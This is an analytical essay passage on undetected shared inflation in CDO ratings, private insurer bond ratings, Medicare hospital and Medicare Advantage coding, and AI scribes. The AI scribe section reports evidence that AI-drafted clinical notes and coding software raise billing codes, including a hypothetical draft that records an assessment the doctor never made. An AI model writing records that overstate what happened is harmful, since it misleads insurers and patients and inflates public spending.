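The agencies' assumptions were partly public. Both published their criteria, and Griffin and colleagues collected most of their data from the agencies' own reports. But the reports usually appeared after the CDO had bought its loans, which was too late for the first investors. Moody's did not disclose its model's output, and the two agencies expressed correlation in different units, so a reader had to convert them before comparing. Someone who did this work could have found the disagreements described above, as well as deals in which the AAA tranche was larger than an agency's own model supported. Checking for these oversized tranches is more useful because it compares a rating with the agency's own standard, and would work even if both agencies were inflating by the same amount.

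Past performance would have falsely reassured investors. Corporate bonds were the obvious outside comparison, since Moody's had graded them on the same scale for decades. Benmelech and Dlugosz's tables show that Moody's downgraded 13.9 per cent of corporate bonds in 2006 but only 1.2 per cent of structured securities. A cautious investor with these figures might well have moved money into CDOs. The comparison counted against structured securities only after the housing market turned. In 2008 their average downgrade was 5.6 notches, compared with 1.8 for corporate bonds in 2002, even though Moody's downgraded 30 per cent of corporate bonds that year.

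Investors had received one useful warning in 2002 and 2003, when Moody's downgraded 4 to 5 per cent of structured tranches by about three notches on average. Many of these tranches came from CDOs of high-yield corporate bonds. Investors reacted by abandoning those CDOs, and new issues in 2003 fell to 2.4 per cent of their 2000 peak. Sales of CDOs based on mortgages kept growing, although the agencies rated them with similar methods.

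Yields offered another check. On the day of issue, anyone could see that CDO notes paid more interest than corporate bonds with the same rating. If the two AAA grades had meant the same thing, investors would have earned the extra interest without taking extra credit risk, but they could explain it as compensation for holding something complicated and hard to sell. Yields also did not help investors tell CDOs apart. Griffin and colleagues found no relationship between a deal's yield at issue and either the agencies' adjustments or their disagreement about its collateral.

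The LIBOR comparison had less of this weakness, because sellers of default insurance formed their own opinions of the banks' health and their prices were partly independent of the submissions. Many buyers of CDOs relied on the rating, and a price that depends on the rating can't be used to check it. From January 2006, a set of indexes that tracked the cost of insuring mortgage securities against default provided a more independent price, but these indexes began to collapse only in the summer of 2007. By 25 September 2008, the index for A-rated securities from early 2006 stood at about 22, on a scale where 100 means full value.

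A rater that issuers don't pay seems the natural outside comparison. Griffin and colleagues cite research which found that Egan-Jones, a small agency that investors paid, rated corporate bonds better than its larger rivals did. They also cite earlier work by Griffin and Tang, which found that the group within S&P that rated new deals used more favourable assumptions than the group that monitored them afterwards. This second comparison holds the agency constant and changes only how close the analysts are to the sale.

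Investors are unlikely to pay for many such ratings unless they are required to, because once a few subscribers know a rating, it is hard to stop others from using it for free. John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, therefore doubts that a subscriber-pays system would develop without regulation. He considers a compromise in which investors choose the agency for a new structured deal and the issuer pays. Bankers could then no longer threaten to take their business to another agency, but this would not correct an error that all the agencies share.

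### Private ratings of insurers' bonds

Since the crisis, US life insurers have bought more and more bonds with private ratings, which an agency discloses only to the issuer and a limited group of investors. The rating still determines how much capital the insurer must hold against the bond. *Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit* (Gschossmann, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of life insurers' bonds with private ratings rose from about 5 per cent at the end of 2020 to 10.4 per cent at the end of 2024. According to S&P Global (2026), privately rated bonds made up 9.7 per cent of new purchases in the third quarter of 2025, or nearly $30 billion, and almost 95 per cent of that amount was investment grade.

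Some of these bonds have an independent assessment of a kind that CDO investors lacked. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which coordinates the US state regulators, grades insurers' investments through its Securities Valuation Office. In 2023, 109 securities moved from the office's grades to private ratings. ThinkAdvisor's *Private Asset Graders Might Be Easy Graders* (2024) reports that about 97 per cent of them received a more favourable grade, and that the average difference was 2.74 notches.

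The comparison is useful because it covers the same securities and the office does not compete for issuers' fees. But the 109 securities were not a random sample. An insurer has little reason to replace an official grade with a worse private one, so the sample probably overstates how generous private ratings are in general. The figures also caused a dispute among the agencies. Fitch relied on them in its own report and, according to The DESK's *Rules & Ratings*, defended itself against accusations of sloppy work by pointing to similar findings from 2022. The NAIC withdrew its report in May 2025.

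Gschossmann and colleagues avoid part of the selection problem by comparing public and private ratings of bonds from the same issuer in the same quarter. The privately rated bonds had capital charges about 1.9 percentage points lower. The charge also fell when a bond switched from a public rating to a private one. Among bonds with the same rating, the privately rated ones yielded about 0.95 percentage points more, roughly the gap between the BBB and BB categories. Investors may be demanding part of that extra yield because the bonds are hard to sell, although the study controls for whether a bond was privately placed. Yields seem to be more informative about ratings here than they were for CDOs, where they were unrelated to the adjustments.

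The study also found that a 2021 reform of the capital rules contributed to the growth. The old rules put bonds into six broad categories, so AAA and A− bonds both carried a charge of 0.39 per cent. The reform created twenty finer categories and set the charge at 0.16 per cent for AAA bonds and 1.02 per cent for A− bonds. Each notch now mattered more, so insurers gained more from a generous rating. Insurers whose existing bonds carried higher charges under the new rules then bought more privately rated bonds, especially if they were short of capital. Their portfolios became safer on paper, but correcting for inflated private ratings removes about half of the improvement.

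This looks more like ratings shopping than the matched AAA grades of 2006. Institutional Investor cites an International Monetary Fund count showing that the three large agencies rated roughly 1,000 private securities in both 2019 and 2023, while the number rated by smaller specialised firms rose from about 2,000 to 7,000. Egan-Jones is now heavily involved in private ratings, and Gschossmann and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found its ratings to be more optimistically biased. An agency that was once a good outside comparison may not remain one.

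Columbia Business School's *Inflated ‘Private’ Ratings Are Masking Credit Risk, Columbia Study Says* (2026) reports that Columbia researchers also conclude that private ratings are more inflated and less accurate than public ones. KBRA's *Private Credit* questions the study's methods and its reading of the evidence. KBRA is a rating agency with a commercial interest in the answer, but its objections may still be right.

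The regulators have since given their own office the power to challenge a rating. By the summer of 2026, an NAIC committee had heard that the delayed system for doing so was operational. Under an NAIC procedural brief, the office can ask to disregard an agency's rating only if it differs from the office's own grade by at least three notches. The average gap in the office's 2023 comparison, 2.74 notches, would have been too small.

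## Medicare billing: correcting a rise in coding across all hospitals

The NAIC's office challenges private ratings one bond at a time. Medicare has a similar problem on a much larger scale, because US hospitals record how sick their own patients are and the programme pays them according to those records. When recorded severity rose across the country, Medicare lowered its prices for every hospital at once. To do that fairly, it has to know how much of the rise was real, and it can't find that out by comparing hospitals with one another.

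### A set price for each kind of case

Until 1983, Medicare reimbursed hospitals after treatment for their reasonable charges. Since then it has paid a flat price for each admission, based on the patient's diagnosis-related group (DRG), a category of cases that need broadly similar care. Tangerås describes this as yardstick competition, because Medicare bases each group's price on the average cost of treating it nationwide, adjusted for local wages and other conditions. A hospital keeps whatever it saves on a case, and the average Medicare stay fell by a quarter between 1980 and 1985.

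Each group has a weight, and the payment is the weight multiplied by a base rate. The base rate for operating costs in fiscal 2027 is $6,848.98, according to the hospital association IHA's *FY 2027 Medicare IPPS FR Rule Summary*. The table applies this rate to three versions of the same illness, with invented weights and no local adjustments.

| What the hospital records | Weight | Payment |
|---|---|---|
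| Pneumonia, no complication | 0.7 | $4,794 |
| Pneumonia with a complication | 0.9 | $6,164 |
| Pneumonia with a major complication | 1.3 | $8,904 |

A code that moves one patient from the middle row to the bottom row raises the hospital's payment by $2,740. If a hospital has only middle-row patients and moves one in ten of them, its average payment rises by 4.4 per cent.

As under Shleifer's rule, a hospital can't raise the price of a DRG by spending more, but its staff choose the codes that determine each patient's DRG. Upcoding means billing a more severe or complex code than the patient's condition or care supports. Coding intensity is a broader term for how severe or complex the codes make patients appear, for a given state of health and treatment. It can rise without upcoding, for instance if a hospital starts recording real complications it used to leave out.

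### Sicker patients or fuller records

The usual measure of recorded severity is the case mix index, the average DRG weight of hospital patients. In 1984 Medicare paid more per patient than it had projected, because cases had shifted towards the higher-paying groups. Carter and Ginsburg (1985), in *The Medicare Case Mix Index Increase*, considered three possible causes. Patients might have needed more care, partly because they were older. Medical practice might have changed, for example if doctors stopped admitting simple cases, leaving a sicker group in hospital. Or hospitals might have coded similar patients differently because diagnoses now affected payment, a practice known as DRG creep.

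Carter and Ginsburg had Medicare bills for comparison from 1981, when hospitals did not yet have this reason to record every complication. They later estimated that changed coding had raised the index by 2.8 per cent by the end of fiscal 1984, the new system's first year.

The timing of the rise pointed to the payment system, but it could not cleanly separate changed coding from changed patients. Carter, Newhouse and Relles (1990), in *How Much Change in the Case Mix Index Is DRG Creep*, therefore went back to the medical charts. They had a nationally representative sample of 7,887 charts coded again, to split the rise in the index between 1986 and 1987 into two parts:

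rise in the billed index = rise under a constant coding standard + rise in the gap between hospitals' codes and that standard

Suppose hospitals' codes give an index of 1.30 one year and 1.34 the next, while the re-coded charts give 1.28 and 1.30. Patients' needs then account for half of the 0.04 rise and changed coding for the other half.

In the real data, about two thirds of the rise was genuine. Most of the rest came from a general change in how completely hospitals coded, and some from changes to the software that assigns DRGs. Carter and colleagues concluded that most of the extra $1 billion Medicare had paid was justified. *Has DRG Creep Crept Up* (Carter, Newhouse and Relles, 1991) found that the index rose by about 3.3 per cent the following year, between 1987 and 1988, which cost Medicare $1.5 billion, and that only half of this rise reflected patients' needs.

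The weakness of this method is that it relies on the charts. If doctors began to write down more of what they saw, a re-coder would find more illness in the later charts and count the increase as real. That would make the estimate of changed coding too low.

Re-coding can also show whom the errors favour. David Hsia and colleagues reported in 1988 that 21 per cent of the hospital records they reviewed had coding errors, and that 62 per cent of the errors favoured the hospital. Carelessness alone would probably produce about as many errors in each direction, so the imbalance suggests that payment influenced the codes. Investigators could have found this pattern even if every hospital had made the same errors at the same rate.

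Looking for outliers would not have produced these estimates, because much of the change in coding occurred across hospitals. Even a hospital whose coding changed more than the rest would have been hard to spot, since the case mix of a heart-surgery centre differs from that of a small rural hospital by far more than the one or two per cent a year at issue.

### The 2008 revision

In fiscal 2008 Medicare replaced the old groups with the Medicare Severity DRGs, which distinguish more finely between levels of severity. The differences in weight between those levels grew, as the trade magazine HFM (2009) explained, so a hospital could gain more by recording a complication. Medicare had seen coding rise after 1983, so the regulations included a pre-emptive cut of 1.5 per cent in hospital rates for fiscal 2008 and 2009.

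The cut was too small. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, later ran the same bills through the old and new grouping software. Sicker patients should raise the index under either version, but better recording of the complications that only the new groups reward should raise it mainly under the new one. CMS estimated that changes in documentation and coding had added 5.4 per cent by 2009. Congress eventually told it to recover $11 billion from hospitals through lower rates. The Federal Register's *FY 2023 IPPS/LTCH PPS final rule* (2022) still had a section on the documentation and coding adjustment, 15 years after the revision.

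Hospitals objected that an across-the-board cut also penalizes those that code accurately. Arithmetically, they are right. Suppose two hospitals treat the same patients as before, but one codes more intensively and raises its index by 3 per cent. After a uniform cut of 1.5 per cent, that hospital is still paid about 1.5 per cent more than before, while the other is paid 1.5 per cent less.

The cut subtracts the average gaming, *ḡ*, from each hospital, leaving *g*ᵢ − *ḡ*. This corrects the shared rise that peer comparison can't detect, but leaves the differences between hospitals that it might reveal. The cut also gives hospitals that code accurately a reason to change their coding, since they will share in the next cut whether or not they contributed to the rise.

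Hospitals could also say that many of the added codes were accurate. That is a good answer to an accusation of fraud, but it doesn't solve the budget problem. If Medicare set its prices when records were less complete, more complete records raise what Medicare pays for the same treatment of the same patient.

### Reports to hospitals above the 80th percentile

Medicare also compares hospitals directly. Its contractors have produced reports, called PEPPER, that show a hospital how its billing compares with others' in areas prone to error, such as the share of patients whose higher payment depends on a single recorded complication. The reports mark a hospital at or above the 80th percentile as a high outlier. This is a suggestion to check its records and doesn't mean it has done anything wrong.

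These reports can help a hospital whose coding has diverged from its peers', but because they use percentile cut-offs, they can't reveal a rise common to all hospitals. If the share of patients with a major complication rises by ten percentage points at every hospital, each hospital gets the same marks as the year before.

For some coding measures, the reports also mark hospitals at or below the 20th percentile, because they may be recording too little. This makes sense when most hospitals code accurately, but if most have increased their coding intensity, a hospital that hasn't changed its practices can fall into the bottom fifth and be marked as possibly missing codes.

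### Private plans and sicker members

Medicare Advantage lets people get their Medicare benefits from a private plan instead of the traditional programme, and 55 per cent of those eligible did so in 2025. Medicare pays the plan a monthly amount for each member, which rises with the member's risk score, a prediction of spending based on age, sex and recorded diagnoses. *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), a report by the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress, gives the example of an 80-year-old man with diabetes. In 2022 his plan would have received $8,010 a year for him, or $11,630 if it had also recorded vascular disease.

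Medicare Advantage plans look for diagnoses in ways that traditional Medicare mostly does not. They send staff to members' homes to assess their health and review medical charts for conditions that doctors did not put on a claim. Chart reviews raised the payment for one in six members, according to *Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026), by the health policy organisation KFF. In traditional Medicare, most diagnoses come from claims by doctors and outpatient clinics. Medicare usually pays them by the procedure, so they have little reason to list every condition a patient has.

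This gives MedPAC a comparison from outside the group of plans. MedPAC assumes that people in the two systems are equally sick on average if they match on age, sex, institutional status (such as living in a nursing home) and eligibility for Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes. It attributes any remaining difference in risk scores to coding intensity.

The law requires a correction for this difference. Since 2010, CMS has reduced every plan's risk scores by the same percentage, at first 3.41 per cent and since 2018 about 5.9 per cent. CMS may cut scores by more than the legal minimum but has never done so. The table shows MedPAC's estimates, with projections for the last two years.

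| Year | Plans' scores above traditional Medicare | After the uniform cut | Extra payments due to coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 17 per cent | 10 per cent | $38 billion |
| 2024 | 14 per cent | 8 per cent | $33 billion |
| 2025 | 12 per cent | 6 per cent | $28 billion |
| 2026 | 10 per cent | 4 per cent | $22 billion |

MedPAC calculates that a cut of 9.3 per cent would have been needed to offset coding fully in 2026. Its latest estimate is that Medicare will pay plans $76 billion more that year than the same people would have cost in traditional Medicare. Most of the excess, $57 billion, comes from favourable selection, meaning that people who join plans tend to cost less than their risk scores predict even before the plans do any coding of their own. (The two parts add up to slightly more than the total because payments would otherwise have been about $3 billion lower than in traditional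 Medicare.)

### Differences between plans

About half of the insurers in MedPAC's analysis, which covered 16 per cent of members, coded less intensively in 2024 than the uniform cut assumes, so the cut leaves them worse off. The hospitals had made the same complaint about their own cut. Eight insurers had scores more than 20 per cent above traditional Medicare's. Among the ten largest insurers, scores ranged from about 8 per cent below traditional Medicare's to 20 per cent above.

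*Insurer-Level Estimates of Revenue From Differential Coding in Medicare Advantage* (2025), a study of 193 insurers, found that the money was also very unevenly spread. UnitedHealth Group received 42 per cent of the $33 billion that plans gained from coding differences in 2021, according to AJMC's (2025) report of the study. MedPAC's figure for that year is only $21 billion after the uniform cut, so the total is less certain than its uneven distribution.

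Intensive coding also gives a plan a competitive advantage. In a hypothetical example from MedPAC, two plans cover identical members who cost $900 a month each. One codes normally and has an average risk score of 0.97, while the other codes more intensively and has a score of 1.03. The first can afford $15 a month in extra benefits such as dental care, and the second can afford $52. Even with the top quality rating, the first could afford only $49. Over time, members would have good reason to leave the plan that codes normally.

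The fall in the table since 2023 comes mostly from a new risk model, V28, which CMS phased in between 2024 and 2026. It removed or limited diagnoses that plans recorded much more often than traditional Medicare did. In 2024, scores were about 9 per cent above traditional Medicare's under the new model, compared with 18 per cent under the old one, and the reduction was generally largest for the most intensive coders. The new model is fairer than a bigger uniform cut, but it is still imprecise. Three insurers that were at 14.5 to 14.9 per cent under the old model were at 0.5, 8.6 and 11.8 per cent under the new one.

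Because plans differ so much, comparing them with one another can still help auditors choose where to look. In *Streamlining oversight in Medicare advantage*, Chang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) studied 128,455 people who moved from traditional Medicare to a plan in 2019. Traditional Medicare has weaker incentives to record diagnoses, so these people's earlier diagnoses gave a common starting point. The researchers compared how often plans in the same local market recorded each condition, adjusting for members' earlier risk. They then combined these comparisons into a national ranking that included plans with no market in common.

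Plans near the top of the ranking gave members fewer of the treatments expected for their recorded conditions. In a simulation, even an imperfect ranking recovered overpayments faster than a random audit, provided the average diagnosis rate was low (10 per cent) and varied widely between plans. Chang and colleagues say that the ranking doesn't measure total misreporting, so Medicare would still need random audits to estimate it.

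### What insurers dispute

Insurers argue that MedPAC greatly exaggerates the problem. In *Before You Read MedPAC's March Report*, a memo for the advocacy group Better Medicare Alliance, Buck (2026) cites an analysis by CMS leaders that put the remaining coding difference at 1.5 to 2 per cent, compared with MedPAC's estimate of 10 per cent. She also says that a change in method nearly quadrupled MedPAC's estimate of overpayments for 2024, and that MedPAC leaves out most beneficiaries and ignores basic differences between the programmes.

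The two estimates measure different things. The CMS analysis applied the new risk model to data from 2022, when the old one was still in use. Adler, Feyman and Ippolito (2026), in *Contextualizing new estimates of coding intensity in Medicare advantage*, add that it assumes insurers would not have changed their behaviour in response to the new model, so it probably overstates how well that model works. KFF considers the CMS result consistent with MedPAC's 4 per cent for 2026, because coding intensity tends to grow. MedPAC measured recent growth of 0.7 percentage points a year under the old model, and four years at that rate would raise 1.5 to 2 per cent to between 4.3 and 4.8 per cent, roughly in line with MedPAC's figure.

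*CMS Effectively Rebuts MedPAC Estimates on Coding Intensity in Medicare* (2025), from the insurers' trade association AHIP, makes a weaker argument. It treats CMS's decision to keep the cut at 5.9 per cent as evidence against MedPAC's higher figure. But CMS has applied the legal minimum every year since 2014, including years when MedPAC's estimates were much lower, so the decision is weak evidence of the true difference.

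Insurers have a better case against the projections. In March 2025 MedPAC projected that scores for that year would be about 16 per cent above traditional Medicare's, and a year later it revised the figure to 12 per cent. Most of the revision came from the first real data under the new risk model and from slower recent growth. *MedPAC Findings Versus the Insurance Industry* (Health Affairs Forefront, 2026) defends MedPAC, stressing that it describes its method fully and submits it to peer review every year. This makes the revisions easy to follow, but a projection for the current year can still be off by several percentage points.

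MedPAC's main assumption, that demographically similar people are equally sick, could also be wrong, because plan members might be sicker in ways that age, sex, Medicaid eligibility and institutional status don't capture. MedPAC added other characteristics, but the result changed little. Measures that don't depend on plans' codes support the assumption more strongly. MedPAC cites a study by Oseran and colleagues, based on medical records and laboratory results, which found that obesity and chronic kidney disease were no more common among plan members. Yet in the data that determine payment, plans had reported obesity 96 per cent more often than traditional Medicare and moderate kidney disease 56 per cent more often. The study did find more diabetes among plan members, so some of the difference in coding may reflect real illness.

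Another study that MedPAC cites followed patients whose doctors joined corporate primary care practices. Five years later the patients' risk scores had risen by 35 per cent, with no corresponding rise in their use of care or in risk scores calculated from their prescriptions. If the patients' health had declined that much, both of those measures should have risen too.

### If traditional Medicare codes more too

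MedPAC can only measure the difference between the two systems. Suppose traditional Medicare's average score is 100 and similar plan members average 110. If doctors in traditional Medicare start recording more diagnoses and its average rises to 106, the measured excess falls from 10 per cent to about 4 per cent, even though the plans have changed nothing. If both averages rise by 6 per cent, the excess stays at 10 per cent, and the comparison would not show that patients in both systems now look sicker than before.

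In payments to plans, a shared rise in coding largely cancels out, as equal gaming does in a ranking. CMS rescales the risk scores to keep the average at 1, and it uses costs in traditional Medicare to estimate how much each diagnosis should add to a score. When traditional Medicare records a condition more often, including in milder cases, each diagnosis tends to predict less extra spending and so adds less to a plan's payment. Hospital payments have no such automatic correction, because a higher DRG weight brings in more money until someone lowers the base rate. Some of that money also reaches the plans, since Medicare bases their payment benchmarks on traditional Medicare spending.

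Hospitals and doctors in traditional Medicare already have some incentive to code more intensively. Medicare pays hospitals by DRG, and groups of doctors in accountable care organisations, which share in any savings they make against a spending target, can benefit if their patients look sicker. MedPAC expects coding to remain more intensive in Medicare Advantage plans, because CMS limits how much these groups' risk scores can grow and because the groups lack the plans' tools for finding diagnoses. *The mechanics of risk adjustment and incentives for coding intensity in Medicare* usefully separates the groups' patients from others in traditional Medicare, which leaves a comparison group whose providers have less incentive to code.

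That group would no longer be a useful reference if hospitals and clinics everywhere adopted software that drafts fuller notes, regardless of what they were paid for. Laboratory results or new examinations of randomly chosen patients would be safer references. Re-coding the charts, which worked well for Carter and colleagues in the 1980s, would help less because the charts would contain the fuller notes.

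## AI scribes: billing patterns as hospitals adopt the same few tools

AI scribes, which listen to medical visits and write the clinical notes, are already common in US hospitals. The notes are the evidence behind the bill, so a scribe that records more can raise what a hospital charges without any change in the patient or the care. If most hospitals used the same few scribes, their bills could rise together, and an insurer looking for outliers would find few. Adoption is still uneven, though, and for now comparing hospitals turns up some whose figures need explaining.

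### From conversation to bill

With the patient's consent, the scribe records the conversation. A large language model drafts a note from the recording, and the clinician reviews, edits and signs it, according to *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*, which describes the Cleveland Clinic's rollout. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* reports that at Stanford, DAX Copilot drafts the history, physical examination, results, and assessment and plan within minutes of the recording ending.

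A coder, or a second piece of software, then turns the note into billing codes. Office visits by established patients have five levels, coded 99211 to 99215, and the higher ones pay more. The level depends on how complex the doctor's decisions were or how long the visit took. Suppose a patient comes in with a cough and mentions that her blood pressure tablets make her dizzy. A hurried doctor might write up only the cough and bill level 3. A scribe would probably record the dizziness too, and the longer note might support level 4. If the doctor changed the prescription, level 4 may well be right, and the old habit of leaving such problems out of the note was under-billing. If the doctor only nodded, but the draft says the doctor assessed the dizziness, the higher code is wrong, though the insurer sees the same bill in both cases.

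For hospital stays, coding software often does more than the scribe to raise billing. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) describes programs that scan the notes, laboratory results and problem lists for secondary diagnoses that could move a stay into a better-paid diagnosis-related group. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025) point out in *Policy brief* that in Medicare Advantage, the plan keeps the extra money from added diagnoses unless its contract shares it with the doctors. A scribe can also raise revenue by freeing time for more visits, which isn't gaming, because the extra patients are seen.

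There is some evidence that notes get fuller when doctors use scribes. *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (Wong, 2026) summarises a study in which scribe use was associated with longer notes and modestly less time spent writing them. Dai and colleagues cite a Texas oncology practice where diagnoses recorded per visit rose from 3.0 to 4.1. They also cite Riverside Health in Virginia, which billed 11 per cent more physician work and recorded 14 per cent more of the diagnoses that count towards risk scores. The Riverside figures come from Abridge, which sells the scribe and has a commercial interest in publicising them. Vendors first marketed scribes as a way to save doctors time, but *AI's unintended consequences* (Axios, 2026) reports that they now also market them as a way to raise revenue.

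### How many products, and how many models

In June 2025, 2,784 of the 6,561 US hospitals kept their records in software from Epic, the largest supplier. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) found that 1,744 of the Epic hospitals, or 62.6 per cent, had adopted an AI scribe. Epic's marketplace listed 12 such products, but DAX Copilot, Abridge and ThinkAndor made up more than 80 per cent of installations.

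The adoption figure overstates how many notes the scribes write. The study counted a hospital as an adopter if its parent health system had installed a scribe or was installing one, even if few of the hospital's doctors used it. *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026), from GAO, the US Congress's investigative office, cites a survey in which the share of clinicians using AI for documentation or coding rose from 21 per cent in 2024 to only 28 per cent in 2026. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* describes a study of five academic health systems in which only 32 per cent of scribe users used the tool in more than half of their visits.

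Epic released its own scribe, AI Charting, in February 2026. Because it is built into records software that hospitals already have, it could take customers from the three leading products or attract hospitals that had not bought any of them. Epic also sells Penny, a tool that automates billing codes. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's AI scribe goes live as EHR giant touts strong adoption* reports that more than 200 organisations use Penny.

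Market shares describe products, which combine a language model with the vendor's own instructions, note templates and links to billing codes. Two scribes built on the same model can therefore write quite different notes. Scribes built on different models can also shift bills in the same direction if their vendors all tune them to record every diagnosis or if the models tend to make similar errors. An Epic spokesperson told Fierce Healthcare that AI Charting uses "a variety of different models" through Microsoft's Azure platform. Microsoft also owns Nuance, which makes DAX Copilot, so these two prominent scribes share a supplier but may not run on the same model. The adoption study did not look at models, so the market could be more or less concentrated than the three products suggest.

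### A tenth of hospitals pull ahead

Wennberg and colleagues work for Blue Health Intelligence, a data company. According to BenefitsPRO (2026), its owners include the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of health insurers. The team analysed the federation's claims for hospital stays from April 2022 to March 2025, keeping only types of stay that a hospital can code at more than one level of severity. They counted a stay as complex if the code indicated a complication or another significant illness. Then they separated out the 10% of hospitals where the share of complex stays had grown most.

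| Quarter | Complex stays, fastest-growing tenth | Complex stays, other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2022 | 46.8 per cent | 51.2 per cent |
| First quarter of 2023 | 50.3 | 53.4 |
| Fourth quarter of 2023 | 54.2 | 53.5 |
| First quarter of 2024 | 56.1 | 54.1 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 59.8 | 55.4 |

The share rose by 13 points in the first group and by 4.2 in the second. Some of that difference is guaranteed because the first group was chosen for its growth. But its share kept rising through most of the three years, so luck is unlikely to explain all of the increase.

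Peer comparison worked here because it was based on growth. Comparing levels would have worked much less well. One of the two groups of hospitals started 4.4 points below the other, was less than a point away from it at the end of 2023, and finished 4.4 points above it. An inspector with only the 2025 figures would have seen a moderately high group and could not have known how much it had risen.

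The timing fits the AI explanation less well than Wennberg and colleagues suggest. They describe 2022 and 2023 as a baseline before hospitals had adopted much AI, yet the fastest-growing tenth of hospitals had already gained 7.4 of their 13 points by the end of 2023. Either these hospitals adopted AI early, or something else, such as an ordinary effort to improve coding, caused much of the increase.

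The claim that the top tenth of hospitals drove much of the rise depends on what one counts. The 4.2-point rise at other hospitals compares a spring with a winter, and the figures run higher in winter. Between the first quarters of 2023 and 2025, the share rose by 9.5 points in the fastest-growing tenth and by 2.0 points in the rest. If the fastest-growing hospitals are of average size, their extra growth accounts for only about a quarter of the overall increase. The remainder is the 2-point rise common to both groups, and comparing hospitals can't show whether that part reflects sicker patients, better records or inflated codes.

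### Anemia without transfusions

Wennberg and colleagues looked at anemia after childbirth to find out whether care had changed along with the codes. Doctors often treat this shortage of red blood cells, which heavy bleeding can cause, with a blood transfusion, and transfusions are reliably recorded in claims. At hospitals where the diagnosis had grown by at least 30 per cent, the share of maternity stays with the diagnosis rose from 4.0 to 12.3 per cent, while the share with a transfusion rose from 0.8 to 1.2 per cent. At the other hospitals, the diagnosis rose from 7.9 to 8.2 per cent of stays and transfusions stayed at 1.1 per cent.

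The diagnosis tripled while transfusions rose by half, from a very low base. Wennberg and colleagues call transfusions flat, which slightly overstates their case, but the gap is still large. It doesn't prove that the new diagnoses were false, because mild anemia may need no transfusion, and a hospital that began recording mild cases would show the same pattern. These hospitals had also started well below the others, so the first few points of the increase may have been catching up.

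One insurer then audited charts from a hospital system that was among the largest national outliers. The diagnosis there had risen from 2.9 per cent of maternity stays in 2022 to 23.5 per cent in 2024. Working with an obstetrician on its staff, the insurer found that fewer than 20 per cent of the audited cases met established clinical criteria for anemia. If those charts were typical, fewer than 5 per cent of the system's maternity patients had the condition in 2024, far below the recorded rate, though the 2022 figure may have been slightly too low.

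The insurer pays the hospital it audited, so the audit is not neutral, and Wennberg and colleagues give neither the number of charts nor the criteria. The result can't be extended to other hospitals, because the insurer audited this one for standing out. The audit does confirm that a very large departure from the local norm was mostly bad coding. Over the same period, the diagnosis rose from 5.8 to 10.9 per cent of all admissions at this hospital and from 4.5 to 5.1 per cent at the others in the same market.

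If every hospital in that market had made the same change, none would have stood out, and the insurer might never have pulled the charts. The transfusion figures would still have been a warning sign, because they compare a hospital's codes with the treatment it gave instead of with other hospitals' codes.

The study's evidence is weakest on whether AI caused the growth. Wennberg and colleagues did not know which hospitals used scribes or coding software. They relied on surveys and on press releases from vendors and their customers, and they did not match the named customers to the hospitals that grew fastest. Human coders could have produced some of the growth.

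The association's second analysis, published in September 2026, put the cost of rising coding intensity at about $942 million between 2023 and 2025, according to Digital Trends' *There’s another reason to scoff at AI*. Hospitals with the fastest growth in coding classified more bowel operations as complex, but their length of stay and use of intensive care, transfusions and repeat operations were similar or lower.

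In *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*, Muoio (2026) reports that Razia Hashmi, the association's vice president of clinical affairs, asked reporters about two similar hospitals treating similar patients: "why would one hospital diverge?" She allowed that some of the coding might be correct but thought technology-assisted upcoding was more likely. Her question is reasonable as long as one of the two hospitals has not changed its coding.

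### Six systems that rose together

*Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination*, by Trilliant Health, which sells healthcare data, followed six large health systems that had announced their use of AI scribes. The table shows the share of established-patient visits that each system billed at level 4 or 5.

| Health system | 2018 | 2024 | Rise in points |
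|---|---|---|---|
| A | 59.8 per cent | 67.2 per cent | 7.4 |
| B | 40.9 | 52.7 | 11.8 |
| C | 65.3 | 72.9 | 7.6 |
| D | 50.4 | 60.2 | 9.8 |
| E | 56.6 | 64.6 | 8.0 |
| F | 47.8 | 57.7 | 9.9 |

All six rose, by an average of about 9 points, but someone who compared only these systems with one another would have ranked them the same in both years. The increases were larger for new patients, at roughly 12 to 20 points.

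The study can't show that scribes caused the increase, because Trilliant picked the six systems for having adopted scribes and did not compare them with systems that had not. Trilliant's earlier research found that the share of visits billed at level 4 across physician offices nationally rose from 38.5 per cent in 2018 to 45.0 per cent in 2023, which suggests that a good part of the increase happened everywhere. The national figures are not directly comparable with those for the six systems, because they leave out level 5 and stop a year sooner. Trilliant also says that adoption sped up mainly in the most recent two years, so most of the period came before scribes were common.

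A change in the billing rules probably contributed. Until 2021, the level of a visit depended partly on how thoroughly the doctor documented the patient's history and physical examination. From January 2021, it depended on medical decision-making or total time, and the lowest code for new patients disappeared. The new rules applied to every practice in the country at once. Trilliant also compared 2021 with 2024, which leaves out the years under the old rules, and found that high-level billing for established patients still rose in every category of diagnosis. It rose from 63.1 to 72.6 per cent for mental and behavioural disorders, and from 33.1 to 35.0 per cent for diseases of the ear. Doctors may have taken a few years to get used to the new rules, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scribes either.

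Trilliant thinks the most likely explanation for the increase is that doctors used to bill too little, whereas the software applies the billing rules consistently and records what busy or cautious doctors left out. Oakes, speaking for Trilliant in TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement*, adds that some doctors had chosen lower billing codes for fear of prosecution under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. Trilliant also argues that fraud is unlikely, because this pattern would require a conspiracy among vendors or among doctors at unrelated health systems.

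That may be right about fraud, which requires knowledge or intent, but the codes could still be inaccurate. A shared tool or rule can push up every provider's bills without any contact between providers. The law makes a similar distinction. National Law Review's *AI in Medical Documentation and Coding* explains that a provider may have to repay money claimed using an inaccurate AI-drafted note, but liability under the False Claims Act depends on what the provider knew.

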